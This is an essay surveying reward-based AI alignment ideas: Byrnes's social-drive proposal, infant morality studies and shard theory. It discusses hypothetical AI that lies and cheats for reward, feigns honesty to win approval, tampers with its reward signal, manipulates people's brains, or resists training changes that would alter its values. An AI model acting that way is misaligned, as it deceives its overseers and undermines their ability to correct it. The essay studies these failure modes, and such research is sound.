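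The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, is this programme's most prominent supporter. In 2016, he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that the brain trains different regions with different inborn objectives. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025, he explained Byrnes's two subsystems at length and argued that AI researchers have paid too little attention to the brain's reward functions. His support makes the research direction more credible, but it isn't evidence for the particular circuit proposed for sympathy.

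In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes how he would use such a circuit. He imagines that a laboratory already has a brain-like AGI that lies and cheats whenever this brings more reward, and that the programmers ask him for a better reward function. In this scenario, other groups are a few months or a year or two behind, and efforts to stop the technology have failed.

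He would not copy every human drive. He would leave out Schadenfreude and Provocation Reward by fixing the "friend or enemy" setting permanently at "friend". An AI could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. He also sees no use for bloodlust, teenage angst or a drive to be feared. But in his theory, people use their own feelings to read those of others, so an AI without any spite might fail to recognise it in people. He therefore considers including a trace of spite, perhaps only during training.

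He would keep both sympathy and approval, because he thinks sympathy alone would be disastrous. An AI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. In people, the wish for approval works against such plans by making them take pride in respecting what others want, even when it wouldn't bring those others the most pleasure.

### Three ingredients

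To build these rewards, Byrnes says, an engineer would need three things.

The AI must have concepts of human emotions, and the reward function must be able to find them. One way is to give the AI emotions of its own and let a Thought Assessor label them, as he thinks the brain does. Another is to have the AI watch many videos of people, then have engineers search its network for the concepts it has formed and label them by hand. He leans towards the second. He doubts that programmers could write the concepts directly, because the concept of sadness is useful only through its links to faces, voices and situations, which the AI has to learn. All the methods would benefit from a detailed theory of human emotions, which nobody has.

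The AI must also use these concepts when it thinks about people. Existing software for recognising faces and speech could replace the inborn detectors. Byrnes would add a small reward just for paying attention to people.

Finally, the thoughts have to produce reward. Video could be enough for sympathy, but the people in a video don't know that the AI exists, so they cannot approve of it. To earn approval, the AI would have to talk with real people who react to what it does. The engineers could decide whose approval counts by writing a program that recognises those people.

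### Two ways to become proud of a virtue

An AI that wants approval could earn it by being honest or by appearing honest. Byrnes therefore asks what makes a person proud of a virtue, and describes two ways this pride can develop, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

On the "person-first" route, Bob admires people who know about wine. He sees that they are impressed when he talks about wine, and he comes to think of himself as a connoisseur. On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves the taste of wine, so he warms to anyone else who loves it. Because he admires those people, he is proud to be like them.

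Byrnes distrusts the person-first route for AI. Suppose an AI wants the approval of an engineer called Hugh. Hugh approves when the AI is honest, but also when it only seems honest, so all the rewards have his approval in common. The AI would probably learn to please Hugh before it learned to be honest, because his next reaction depends directly on how the AI comes across.

Byrnes prefers to start from a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. Avoiding confusion is useful to almost any capable program, so this drive does not make an AI safe by itself. But combined with social drives, it might make the AI admire people who see clearly and speak plainly, and take pride in doing the same. Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty this way. His favourite plan is therefore an AI with the temperament of a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", which would study how to protect the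 world from dangerous AI and tell people what it concluded.

Byrnes calls the design convoluted and grants that nobody who knew only about algorithms would have thought of it. The main evidence for it is his reading of his own character. Even if he is right about himself, many people who love understanding things are not especially honest, so the drive can't be enough to make someone honest. He plans to study how inborn drives produce different adult personalities, which might reveal what else is needed.

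### Four difficulties

**Who counts as a person.** An AI's detectors for people might miss some people, and it could then be as indifferent to them as most of us are to bacteria. If the detectors also respond to dolls, the AI could spend resources on the welfare of dolls. Inborn detectors don't fully determine what humans care about either, since people can start caring about bees because their friends do. Byrnes would tune the AI to care about people and not animals, on the grounds that people mostly want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice from them. That would protect animals only weakly, since treating them well often does require sacrifice.

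Byrnes considers whether good conduct can survive a large gap in power. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AI might be certain that nobody would catch it, and it might also gain people's admiration by altering their brains. But Byrnes worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't mind, and he readily annoys people when he is sure he is right, so he seems to be protecting his self-image. Some people also try to live up to figures whose opinion they cannot manipulate, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. He concludes that some virtues can survive a large imbalance of power, but only if the motives develop in the right way. Human history offers limited reassurance, because even dictators have had to worry about rivals.

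An AI's pursuit of outcomes might crowd out its virtues. For example, an AI might want people to feel as much pleasure as possible and also want to respect their customs. It could satisfy both by gradually changing the customs until everyone accepted a life of drugged bliss. Byrnes replies that an AI proud of respecting people would notice what it was doing and object. He adds that the problem disappears with very weak sympathy and is certain with very strong sympathy, so some strength in between should make sympathy useful without letting it dominate. He doesn't know what that strength is, and the argument doesn't guarantee that it exists, since sympathy might become dangerous before it becomes strong enough to be useful.

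**Whether to keep updating the AI's values.** If people keep labelling the AI's acts as good or bad, it will eventually meet situations, such as those created by new technology, in which the labels no longer match what people meant, and Goodhart's law applies. If people stop labelling, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Whether to fix particular values, such as opposition to torture, is a similar dilemma. An AI with fixed values can't improve morally and may behave strangely when its ideas change, but nobody can predict what an AI without fixed values will want. Byrnes leans towards continued updating without fixed values, because human societies already live that way. He hopes that the AI would take care to preserve whatever mattered most to it.

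He says that he hates the plan as a whole and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of seems worse. Even if the AI turned out as he hopes, people might not believe its warnings.

### Objections from outside

Some critics doubt that any reward function could be safe, because a capable system that maximizes a single number will tend towards extremes, and adding sympathy to approval still produces a single number. Byrnes can answer that evolution also used something like a sum of drives, and most people don't pursue any one of them without limit. Rewards that fade as a need is met, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory of hunger, would also help. But people have limited power and live among others who can stop them. The critics also advise relying on other safeguards, such as inspecting what a network has learned. This is compatible with Byrnes's plan, which already needs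 such inspection to label the emotions.

A reader of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggested making AI averse to risk instead, drawing on a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such an AI would value the first few hundred dollars far more than the next billion, so it would take a guaranteed payment over a gamble on seizing the world. Byrnes replied that the same caution could make it dishonest. Suppose it gets $500 whenever people accept its advice about preventing a catastrophe. People might reject honest advice, so the AI may give them pleasing but useless advice that is sure to earn the money.

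A more philosophical objection is that copying the brain's cost functions would not make a machine value anything. A hungry animal will die if it doesn't eat, but a program that lowers a number has nothing at stake. As with Hinton's maternal instincts, a designer can reply that safety depends on how the machine acts, whatever it feels. But the objection also has a practical form, which is that a machine could learn to want the reward signal itself and tamper with it, without caring about the people whose happiness was supposed to produce it. Byrnes distinguishes reward from desire for this reason. The reward is a signal in the brain, but a person usually comes to want whatever she was thinking about just before the signal arrived, such as a friend's recovery. Whether a very capable machine would learn in the same way is an open question.

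The programme may also target the wrong kind of machine. Much of a language model's good behaviour comes from human text, and if such models are enough for general intelligence, nobody may ever build the brain-like AGI these drives are meant for. Byrnes accepts that his plan is moot if his assumptions fail, but he expects the field to return to systems that learn mainly from reward. One of his reasons is that a person learns to drive in about 30 hours, while self-driving cars took many experts and billions of dollars. That comparison leaves out the years a learner has already spent seeing and moving, and the century people spent designing roads for human drivers. Language models have also become much more capable since he first made this prediction. But their developers now train them with reward too, so research on what to reward could be useful even if he is wrong.

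### First attempts at artificial empathy

Nobody has built the circuit Byrnes describes, but researchers have tried simpler forms of empathy in artificial agents. In 2025 Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man used reinforcement learning to train pairs of simulated agents, rewarding each agent for keeping its own internal state, such as its energy, near a set point. Some agents could observe their partner's state, while for others the partner's distress directly worsened their own. Only agents with this direct link learned to help. Observing a partner's need was not enough, just as the salt lever attracted rats only when their own bodies needed salt.

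The experiment supports Byrnes's view that sympathy has to enter through the reward. But Yoshida and Man could connect one agent's state to another's because both were variables in the same program. A real AI would have to infer a person's feelings from words and expressions, a problem that Byrnes's Thought Assessors and labelled concepts are supposed to solve.

Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio took a different approach, training language models to process statements about themselves and about others in more similar ways. The idea came from research on empathy in the brain. To test the models, they told each one that a burglar wanted to steal one of its possessions and asked which room it would send him to. A model with 7 billion adjustable numbers misled the burglar in 73.6 percent of its answers before training and 17.2 percent afterwards. In a model with 27 billion, the rate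 fell from 100 to 9.3 percent.

The models became more honest in this test, but telling a burglar where the valuables are doesn't obviously show sympathy. Making "self" and "other" more alike could interfere with caring, because a helper has to know whether she or the other person is hungry. In Byrnes's theory, the signal for "thinking of a person" distinguishes the two, so someone who sees a starving friend gives her the food instead of eating it.

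## Whether infants prefer those who help

Byrnes derives human kindness from drives that are not themselves moral, such as the discomfort of thinking about a friend in pain. Some developmental psychologists think evolution also gives babies the ability to tell helpful acts from harmful ones, and a preference for those who help, before anyone teaches them. Most of their evidence comes from puppet shows, and a large replication published in 2024 casts doubt on much of it.

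### The climber on the hill

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, reports the best-known experiment. Babies of six and ten months watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a steep hill and slide back. Sometimes a second shape pushed it to the top from below, and sometimes a third pushed it down from above. Once the babies had lost interest, an experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper, and so did all 12 six-month-olds.

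Other babies chose between one of these characters and a neutral one. At both ages, seven of eight preferred the helper to the neutral character, and seven of eight preferred the neutral character to the hinderer. Babies seemed both to like helpers and to dislike hinderers. When the climber was an object without eyes that never moved by itself, babies had no clear preference for the shape that pushed it up, so they were not simply choosing whatever went uphill.

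The babies had never met the characters and had nothing to gain from the help. Hamlin argued in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (2013) that people have an innate moral core, which stays essentially intact throughout life and limits how later experience can change their morality.

Damian Scarf and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). The climber bounced when it reached the top, and babies may just like bouncing. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer pushed it down, most babies chose the hinderer. Hamlin answered in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) that the climber's gaze matters more than the bouncing. Babies can recognise help only if they can tell what the climber wants, and the climber shows this by looking towards the top of the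 hill.

### ManyBabies 4

Several laboratories could not repeat the result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) ran the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that jointly repeat well-known infant studies, then attempted a much larger replication. Kelsey Lucca led the project, Hamlin helped organise it, and *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports the results. The 37 laboratories replaced the live show with a standard film and added a control film in which the climber was an inert object. They tested 1,018 babies aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, of whom 567 gave usable results. *Examining the Robustness of Neural Correlates of Infants’ Sociomoral Evaluations*, by Soleimani, Tan and colleagues, states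 that 49 percent reached for the helper.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between this figure and the 93 percent found in 2007. If about half of the 567 babies saw the social film, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the true rate for that film is probably between 43 and 55 percent. The published report concludes that the preference is weaker than psychologists had thought, appears later, or doesn't exist.

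In *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), Michael Frank, one of the researchers involved, says it is too early to choose between two explanations. One is that the original result and its successful replications were false positives or had some hidden flaw. The other is that the new film may have been a poor one, perhaps because it moved too fast for babies to follow. Running the study in 37 laboratories would not correct for this, since they all showed the same film. Frank admits that the second explanation is not very comforting either, because experts designed the film specifically to bring out the effect.

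Hamlin and her colleagues accept the result but do not conclude that infants have no preference for helpers. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, point out that the average across all studies, including those that failed to find the preference, still favours helpers. An updated meta-analysis, *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, pools 181 results from 4,036 infants and finds that 64 percent prefer the kinder character. The analysis detected no publication bias, but effects were smaller in larger studies. Selective publication can produce that pattern, but large studies may also differ in other ways, such as using films.

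Woo and colleagues also ran a new experiment over video calls. Twenty-four 11-month-old babies watched films in which a bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit gave the ball back while another ran off with it. Afterwards both rabbits appeared on the screen, and 22 of the babies looked longer at the helpful one. But the preference became unreliable when one rabbit did the opposite of its usual act once, after four consistent acts. Only 27 of 48 babies then looked longer at the kinder rabbit.

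### Five-day-old babies

Even a reliable preference at six months need not be innate, because by then a baby has often seen people help each other. Geraci, Surian and colleagues therefore tested babies about five days old in a hospital in Sicily (*Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, 2025). They showed the babies two silent films side by side, for a minute at a time. In one, a grey ball tried to roll up a slope and a second ball pushed it to the top, while in the other the second ball pushed it to the bottom.

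Fourteen of the 18 newborns looked longer at the helping film. The average looking time was 46 seconds for that film and 30 for the other. In a preregistered replication with a second group of 18, 14 again looked longer at the helping film. When the pushed ball never moved by itself, only 6 of 18 babies looked longer at the upward push. In a simpler experiment, 14 of 18 looked longer at a ball approaching another ball than at one backing away.

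| Study | Age | Display | Measure | Favoured the helper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* | 6 and 10 months | Live show | Reaching | 26 of 28 |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | 14 to 16 months | Film | Reaching | 16 of 32 |
| ManyBabies 4 | 5.5 to 10.5 months | Film | Reaching | 49% |
| Geraci and colleagues | 5 days | Film | Looking | 28 of 36 |
| Woo and colleagues | 11 months | Film, at home | Looking | 22 of 24 |

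In these five studies, babies who watched films looked longer at the helper but weren't more likely to reach for it. That could mean that looking is the more sensitive measure, or that looking longer at a character isn't the same as liking it. According to the notes for It's Innate's podcast interview *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), Hamlin has recently had trouble repeating classic findings in the laboratory but not online, which suggests that the setting matters too.

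The newborn study is the best evidence so far for something innate, but the groups were small and the team lost access to the hospital before it could repeat the control. Oddly, newborns in that control looked longer at the inert ball going down than going up during the first minute, so something besides helping can attract their attention in such films. Geraci and colleagues say the babies may have been responding to social alignment, meaning that one ball acts in line with the other, without judging anyone to be good.

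If so, the address problem is manageable, because two shapes moving in the same direction form a visual pattern, as a looming disc does. Geraci and colleagues suggest that areas of the visual cortex may detect it. That would be hard to reconcile with Byrnes's view that the cortex learns from scratch. But nobody recorded the newborns' brain activity, and the brainstem might detect the pattern instead.

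Brain recordings from older babies have not settled what the preference means. Soleimani and colleagues measured electrical activity in the brains of babies of 6 and 12 months as they looked at pictures of puppets that had helped or hindered another puppet with a box. A signal that researchers associate with social perception was stronger for hinderers, and one associated with attention did not differ between the two. But in an earlier study with the hill, the social signal was stronger for helpers. Babies' brains apparently distinguish the two characters, but researchers can't tell from the signal which one they like.

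Babies may also see help as a sign that the helper is close to this particular climber, rather than that the helper is good in general. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* argues that much of the earlier evidence fits this interpretation.

### Toddlers who help

From early in their second year, children also help people themselves, which takes more effort than preferring a helper. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds would pick up a clothes peg that an adult had dropped and could not reach, or open a cabinet for someone whose hands were full. They seldom picked up the peg when the adult had thrown it down on purpose. *Why help others?* also describes a test in which children of two and a half could pull one lever to get a treat for themselves or another to get a treat for a partner as well. Most chose the second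 lever, and the partner's own earlier choices did not affect their decision.

Toddlers do not seem to help in order to get a reward. In 2008 Warneken and Tomasello gave some 20-month-olds a toy each time they helped, and those children later helped less than others who had received praise or nothing. In 2012 Robert Hepach and colleagues measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, while an adult struggled to reach something. The pupils shrank again when the child helped, and about as much when somebody else did. The children evidently wanted the adult to get help, whether or not it came from them.

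Some toddlers will give up food to help a stranger. Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and colleagues reported in 2020 that 58 percent of 19-month-olds handed a piece of fruit to a stranger who tried to reach it but couldn't. Among toddlers who were due for a meal, 37 percent did.

Adults have usually encouraged such behaviour by then. In 2017 Audun Dahl and colleagues encouraged and praised some infants during simple helping tasks. Among infants under 15 months, those who were encouraged helped twice as often as those who were not, and they kept helping more for several trials after the encouragement stopped. Older infants helped equally often either way. Encouragement therefore seems to matter while helping is new, but it only works if an infant already finds praise or joint activity rewarding.

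### Fairness in seven societies

If a sense of fairness were part of an innate core, it should develop in much the same way everywhere. Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe, Warneken and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter laid out sweets for both children. One child then chose between pulling a green handle, which gave each child the sweets on their side, and a red handle, which tipped all the sweets away so that neither got any.

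| Offer | Child who decides gets | Partner gets | Where children came to refuse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disadvantageous | 1 | 4 | All seven societies, by middle childhood |
| Advantageous | 4 | 1 | Canada, Uganda and the United States, at later ages |

A child who refuses one sweet because her partner would get four may care about fairness, or she may just hate getting less. Rivalry is a weaker explanation for refusing four sweets because the partner would get only one, and this is the kind of refusal that varied between societies. In 2023 Dorsa Amir and colleagues reanalysed the data with a model that also used how long children took to decide. The differences between societies came mainly from how strongly children favoured accepting or refusing, and less from habits such as tending to pull one handle.

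In 2020, Bailey House and colleagues studied eight societies to find the source of such differences. Adults' generosity followed what people in their society considered right. In all eight societies, children became more responsive in middle childhood to being told which choice was right, and their own sharing began to differ between societies at about the same ages. House and colleagues infer that people share a psychology for learning norms and behave differently because their local norms differ.

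### Three explanations

Hamlin's proposed moral core best explains the newborn results, since newborns have had almost no chance to learn what helping is. It also explains why babies have favoured kinder characters in many kinds of scene, from returning a ball to sharing fairly. An animal that depends on cooperation would benefit from picking good partners early. But ManyBabies 4's failure to find a preference for helpers weakens the evidence from older babies, and the newborns' interest may not be moral at all. Even if the core exists, it leaves much about fairness undetermined, as the four-sweets offer shows.

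Children may also inherit social drives and acquire their morals through them. A child who feels bad when others are in trouble will help, and one who wants the approval of people she admires (Byrnes's Approval Reward) will adopt whatever those people approve of. This explains how helping can appear early everywhere while rules of fairness differ from place to place. In 2012 Jan Engelmann, Esther Herrmann and Tomasello found that five-year-olds shared more and stole less when another child was watching, whereas being watched made no difference to chimpanzees. Hepach's two-year-olds were content when somebody else did the helping, which fits sympathy better than a wish for approval. The weakness of this explanation is that it can account for almost any result, because it can appeal to either drive and no circuit has been identified for either.

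In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes rejects the idea that people inherit mechanisms specialised for norms. She divides normative behaviour into complying with rules, enforcing them on others and commenting on them. Much of it, she argues, comes from ordinary processes that people share with other animals, such as learning from reward and punishment. A child scolded for grabbing a toy, for example, comes to value grabbing less. Children develop explicit thinking about rules later, as they argue and reason with the people around them, so each generation passes on both the norms and the ability to think about them.

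Heyes's opponents cite a 2008 experiment by Hannes Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello in which three-year-olds protested when a puppet broke the rules of a game they had just learned. She can reply that three-year-olds have already heard thousands of corrections. Similarly, the common pattern that House and colleagues found could reflect either an inherited psychology of norms or the fact that adults in every society correct children.

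In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Heyes grants that children inherit an unusual tolerance of other people, a tendency to find company rewarding, and an interest in faces and voices. Her disagreement with the theory of social drives is about how specialised the inherited rewards have to be. The fairness studies support some combination of inherited social motives and locally learned norms. The case for a moral core in Hamlin's sense depends heavily on whether other laboratories can repeat the newborn result.

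Each view implies different work for someone trying to reproduce human morality in a machine. If there is a moral core, the engineer has to identify the judgements in it and build them in, but the newborn experiments offer little more than a preference for certain patterns of movement. If morality grows from social drives, the engineer needs the right rewards and decent people for the machine to please. If Heyes is right, fairly general rewards and learning methods would be enough, and most of the effort should go into the machine's upbringing: who corrects it, what they correct, and how they explain their reasons.

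## Shard theory: values grown from simple rewards

Heyes thinks children can acquire morality from fairly general rewards and a good upbringing. In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, made a similar claim about nearly everything people value. According to their "shard theory", human values grow out of crude inborn rewards through learning. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), describes it as an attempt to explain how a learner's past rewards relate to the values it ends up with. Pope and Turner hoped that engineers could use this relation to grow chosen values in an AI.

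### From a sip of juice to an adult's values

Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain learns from scratch, and that it acquires concepts by constantly predicting what it will sense next. They also assume that inborn circuits produce reward for simple things such as sugar on the tongue. The brain then strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to the reward, a process that AI researchers call credit assignment.

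Shard theory's main example is a baby who likes juice. She waves her arms, happens to close her hand on a pouch of juice and gets some in her mouth. The sugar triggers reward, and her brain strengthens the link between seeing a pouch and grabbing it. At first this only works when the pouch is in front of her. She then learns that things behind her still exist and that the fridge has juice in it. One day the thought of the fridge leads her to crawl to the kitchen, where she gets juice, and that thought gains influence over her actions too. By age three she can plan to get juice, for instance by asking her father.

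A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in situations like those where it was rewarded. The girl's juice shard is strong in the kitchen and mostly inactive at the swimming pool. Pope and Turner expect most shards to pursue goals only in the limited sense that a thermostat or a bacterium does.

Other rewards produce other shards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Turner worked, uses the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend or to tell a joke. With enough repetition, this produces a friendship shard.

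Suppose the girl is now 16, a friend is visiting and there is one carton of juice left. The juice shard favours plans in which she drinks it, and the friendship shard favours plans in which her friend does. Pope and Turner describe the shards as bidding for plans based on the outcomes she expects. Sharing the carton may get enough support from both shards to be chosen. After many such conflicts, she might adopt a rule, such as serving guests first. Other people's approval can strengthen the rule until she values it for itself, and as an adult she may follow it without thinking about approval.

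The theory explains why people's kindness depends so much on the situation. Many people who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child do not give money that could save a child far away. Their rewards for helping mostly came when they could see the person in trouble, so the shard is active in those situations. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because an inborn instinct to help people nearby would have the same effect.

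### Does an agent want its reward?

Turner, who developed the argument with Pope, argued in 2022 that an agent trained by reinforcement learning need not want reward. Reward changes a network so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did, and an agent could earn a great deal of reward this way without having any concept of reward. Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as training an agent to maximise reward, which leads many readers to conclude that a trained agent wants it.

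In one of Turner's examples, an engineer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and carry it to a bin. Later the robot works out what the button does. Turner thinks it would have no reason to seize the button, because thoughts about the button have never led to reward. He thinks it would even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and ignore rubbish.

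The same reasoning could explain why people might refuse to stimulate their own reward centres. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that sent a current into their brains, and some pressed it hundreds of times an hour. A woman who loves her children could refuse a similar electrode even if she believed it would feel better than anything else. She judges the plan by its effect on her children, and she expects she would neglect them. Her reward circuits would respond strongly to the current, but she has never felt it, so nothing has strengthened the thought of using it.

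This explains only why people refuse before the first dose. Someone who tries the electrode may well come to want it, as the rats did. Turner therefore advises keeping the button away from an AI until it can foresee what pressing it would do, the way parents keep cocaine away from a baby.

One objection is that some learning algorithms provably find whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Turner replies that the proofs assume a learner that tries every action again and again, which no real agent could survive. He also points to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making them want as many children as possible.

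Planning is a more serious problem for his claim. Turner was writing about simple algorithms that directly adjust an agent's tendencies to act. An agent that predicts the reward of each possible plan and chooses the plan with the highest is aiming at reward by design. The writer Gwern Branwen considers reward the goal for a broad range of algorithms, according to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*. A simple algorithm can even produce an agent that uses reward in this way. In 2016 Jane Wang and colleagues trained a network on many small gambling tasks, giving it its winnings as input after each choice. After they stopped adjusting the network, it could still explore a new gamble and settle on the option that paid best.

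The philosopher de Font Reaulx described a related puzzle about people in a 2026 talk. Whatever serves as reward in a person should be simple enough to be an inborn signal, but also something the person tries to achieve. Shard theory drops the second requirement. It holds that the inborn signal changes the brain, while the person pursues other things, such as friendship or juice.

### The proposal for AI

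On the podcast AXRP in 2023, Pope used an analogy with copying a painting to explain why he would copy human learning. A photograph reproduces the painting's colours more exactly than a second painter could, but it misses the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. The second painter also reproduces some features that nobody thought to list. Pope expects human values to have many unlisted features, so he wants an AI to acquire its values by the process that produces them in people. He thinks this is feasible because both brains and language models learn mostly by prediction, with some learning from reward. The analogy works only if training an AI is similar enough to a human childhood, and an AI lacks a child's body and drives.

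Turner gave a more detailed plan in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. The plan aims to produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds, and in this scenario it doesn't matter if the AI kills everyone. Turner chose diamonds so that he could avoid defining human values and focus on whether simple methods can give an AI one chosen value.

1. Engineers train a network to predict what it will see and to imitate people in a simulation, some of whom walk towards diamonds. The network acquires a concept of diamonds.
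2. They reward it for approaching diamonds while it is still too simple to think about its own training. This strengthens a diamond shard.
3. They give it harder tasks, such as mazes with a diamond at the end, so that the shard remains active as the AI becomes more capable.
4. Eventually the AI understands how training changes it, and it avoids changes that would make it care less about diamonds.

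The engineers don't have to define a diamond or write a reward function that would be safe to maximise. But they still have to decide several things that evolution, parents and chance determine for a child.

| What has to be settled | For a child | For the diamond AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers reward, and how strongly | Genes | Engineers choose the events and the amounts |
| How the network learns | Genes | Engineers choose its structure and learning rates |
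| Which concepts exist when reward arrives | Depends on what the child has seen and done | Engineers choose the early training data |
| The order of experiences | Parents and luck | Engineers put diamonds first and mazes later |
| Whether the wanted value has formed | Others judge from behaviour | Engineers need a test, or a way to read the network |

To build a kind AI, engineers would also have to decide which events to treat as evidence of kindness. They could reward the AI when someone smiles, but people also smile when they are flattered.

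Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that the plan would fail early. An AI trained only on diamonds would remain unintelligent, and one trained on many other tasks would pick up other aims. It might come to value glittering things, or being near a diamond rather than increasing the number of diamonds. Turner agreed in the discussion of *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that the right shard might not form, and called this a primary way he expects the plan to go wrong, but he considers it a research question that fairly simple methods could plausibly solve.

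Engineers' mistakes in giving rewards cause a similar problem. Suppose they reward the AI for approaching 100 stones, five of which are glass. The concept "diamond" fits 95 of the rewards, while "whatever the engineers take for a diamond" fits all 100, so training could favour the second concept. Turner answers that the rewards don't have to be perfect as long as they strengthen the right thoughts before the AI can model its engineers, which makes the order of training crucial.

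A good shard might also lose influence later, as the AI reflects on its conflicting values. Turner thinks many such agents would eventually settle on one consistent set of goals. He expects those goals to be a compromise among the shards, but one group could instead dominate the rest.

### Geoffrey Miller's objection from genetics

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in October 2022 that shard theory is close to a "blank slate" view of human nature. He cited a large body of research on heritability, the share of differences between people that is associated with genetic differences.

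| What the studies measured | Heritability |
| --- | --- |
| 17,804 human traits, pooled from 2,748 papers on twins | 0.49 on average |
| Political values | About 0.40 |
| The five main personality traits | About 0.40 |
| Intelligence | About 0.20 in infancy and 0.80 in adulthood |
| Behaviour of other animals, from 476 estimates | 0.24 on average |

In the pooled twin studies, growing up in the same home typically had a negligible effect. Miller also argued that if genes only set up a few rewards and experience shaped everything else, heritability should fall as people get older. The heritability of intelligence rises with age, and one study found the same for helpful behaviour between the ages of two and seven.

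Miller's genomic evidence includes studies that search many people's DNA for variants associated with risk tolerance, impatience, antisocial behaviour and sexual orientation. He accepted that no good studies of this kind existed yet for political, religious or moral beliefs. He also pointed out that more than 80 percent of genes are active in at least one of 190 brain structures, and that genetic differences affect wiring throughout the cortex.

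Defenders of the theory replied that genes can affect values through rewards. If one child finds new experiences twice as rewarding as another does, the two could grow up with very different values even though neither inherited an opinion about travel or politics. Genes could also affect how learning works, such as how strong curiosity is or when a brain region stops changing easily.

Byrnes argued that these differences can take years to show. Suppose Alice has inborn rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but she grows up without hearing any. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she is more likely to find the ideas that suit her. The heritability of political views would then rise with age even though people learn those views. Inborn rewards can also change as the body matures, as when sex drive increases at puberty. The findings on wiring also fit Byrnes's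 view, since he accepts that genes set the large-scale layout of the cortex.

Pope's rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. In his view, shard theory is about how genes influence values, and it rules out only extreme genetic determinism. This reconciles the theory with Miller's figures, but it also means twin studies can provide little evidence for it, since it is compatible with almost any result they are likely to produce.

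The negligible effect of a shared home is a bigger problem for the AI proposal. If differences between ordinary homes affect adult values so little, the order of early experiences may matter less than Turner's plan requires. But about half of the variation in the twin studies is not genetic, and some of that may come from experiences siblings don't share. Programmers can also control a program's rewards more precisely than parents can control a child's.

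Miller also argued that evolution can evidently build motives such as avoiding predators and recognising mates and offspring, since thousands of species have them, even if nobody can work out how the genes do it. Turner had argued that genes cannot point to learned concepts such as death, which Miller called a failure of imagination. Turner replied that evolution can make people avoid deadly things without building a circuit for the idea of death. He added that biologists would rarely notice a case where evolution had failed to build a useful motive. For example, frogs might never evolve a fear of a dangerous undercurrent if it gave no sign that an inborn circuit could detect.

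### Where Byrnes differs

Pope and Turner took much of their neuroscience from Byrnes, who agrees that most of what adults want is learned. But he would call these learned wants "desires", and he complains that calling them "values" causes confusion.

Byrnes also disagrees that the inborn rewards are crude. He guesses that describing them would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult has learned to want. If friendship grows from something as simple as a reward for smiles, an engineer might reproduce it in an AI with little effort. But if it depends on intricate circuits, the engineer has to work out what those circuits do, which is why Byrnes wants to design social drives deliberately.

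Byrnes is also cautious about comparing programmers with parents. Programmers could reward an AI whenever they liked, and he expects that they would get a well-behaved AI if they could also read its thoughts perfectly and reward only the right ones. Parents have neither power. Adults mostly let their values drift, and they could not rewrite their own brainstems if they tried. So human experience is poor evidence that an AI would protect the values it learned early, which is the last step of Turner's plan.

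### What trained agents do

Early experiments with game-playing agents supported the claim that reward need not become the goal. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to pursue neither reward nor the coin, so the result supports the theory but is equally a warning to designers that an agent may not learn the goal they intended.

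In 2023 Turner and colleagues studied a similar network that controlled a mouse in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. The researchers found parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and they could partly steer the mouse by changing those parts. This is what shards should look like, although a small network in a maze is weak evidence about human values.

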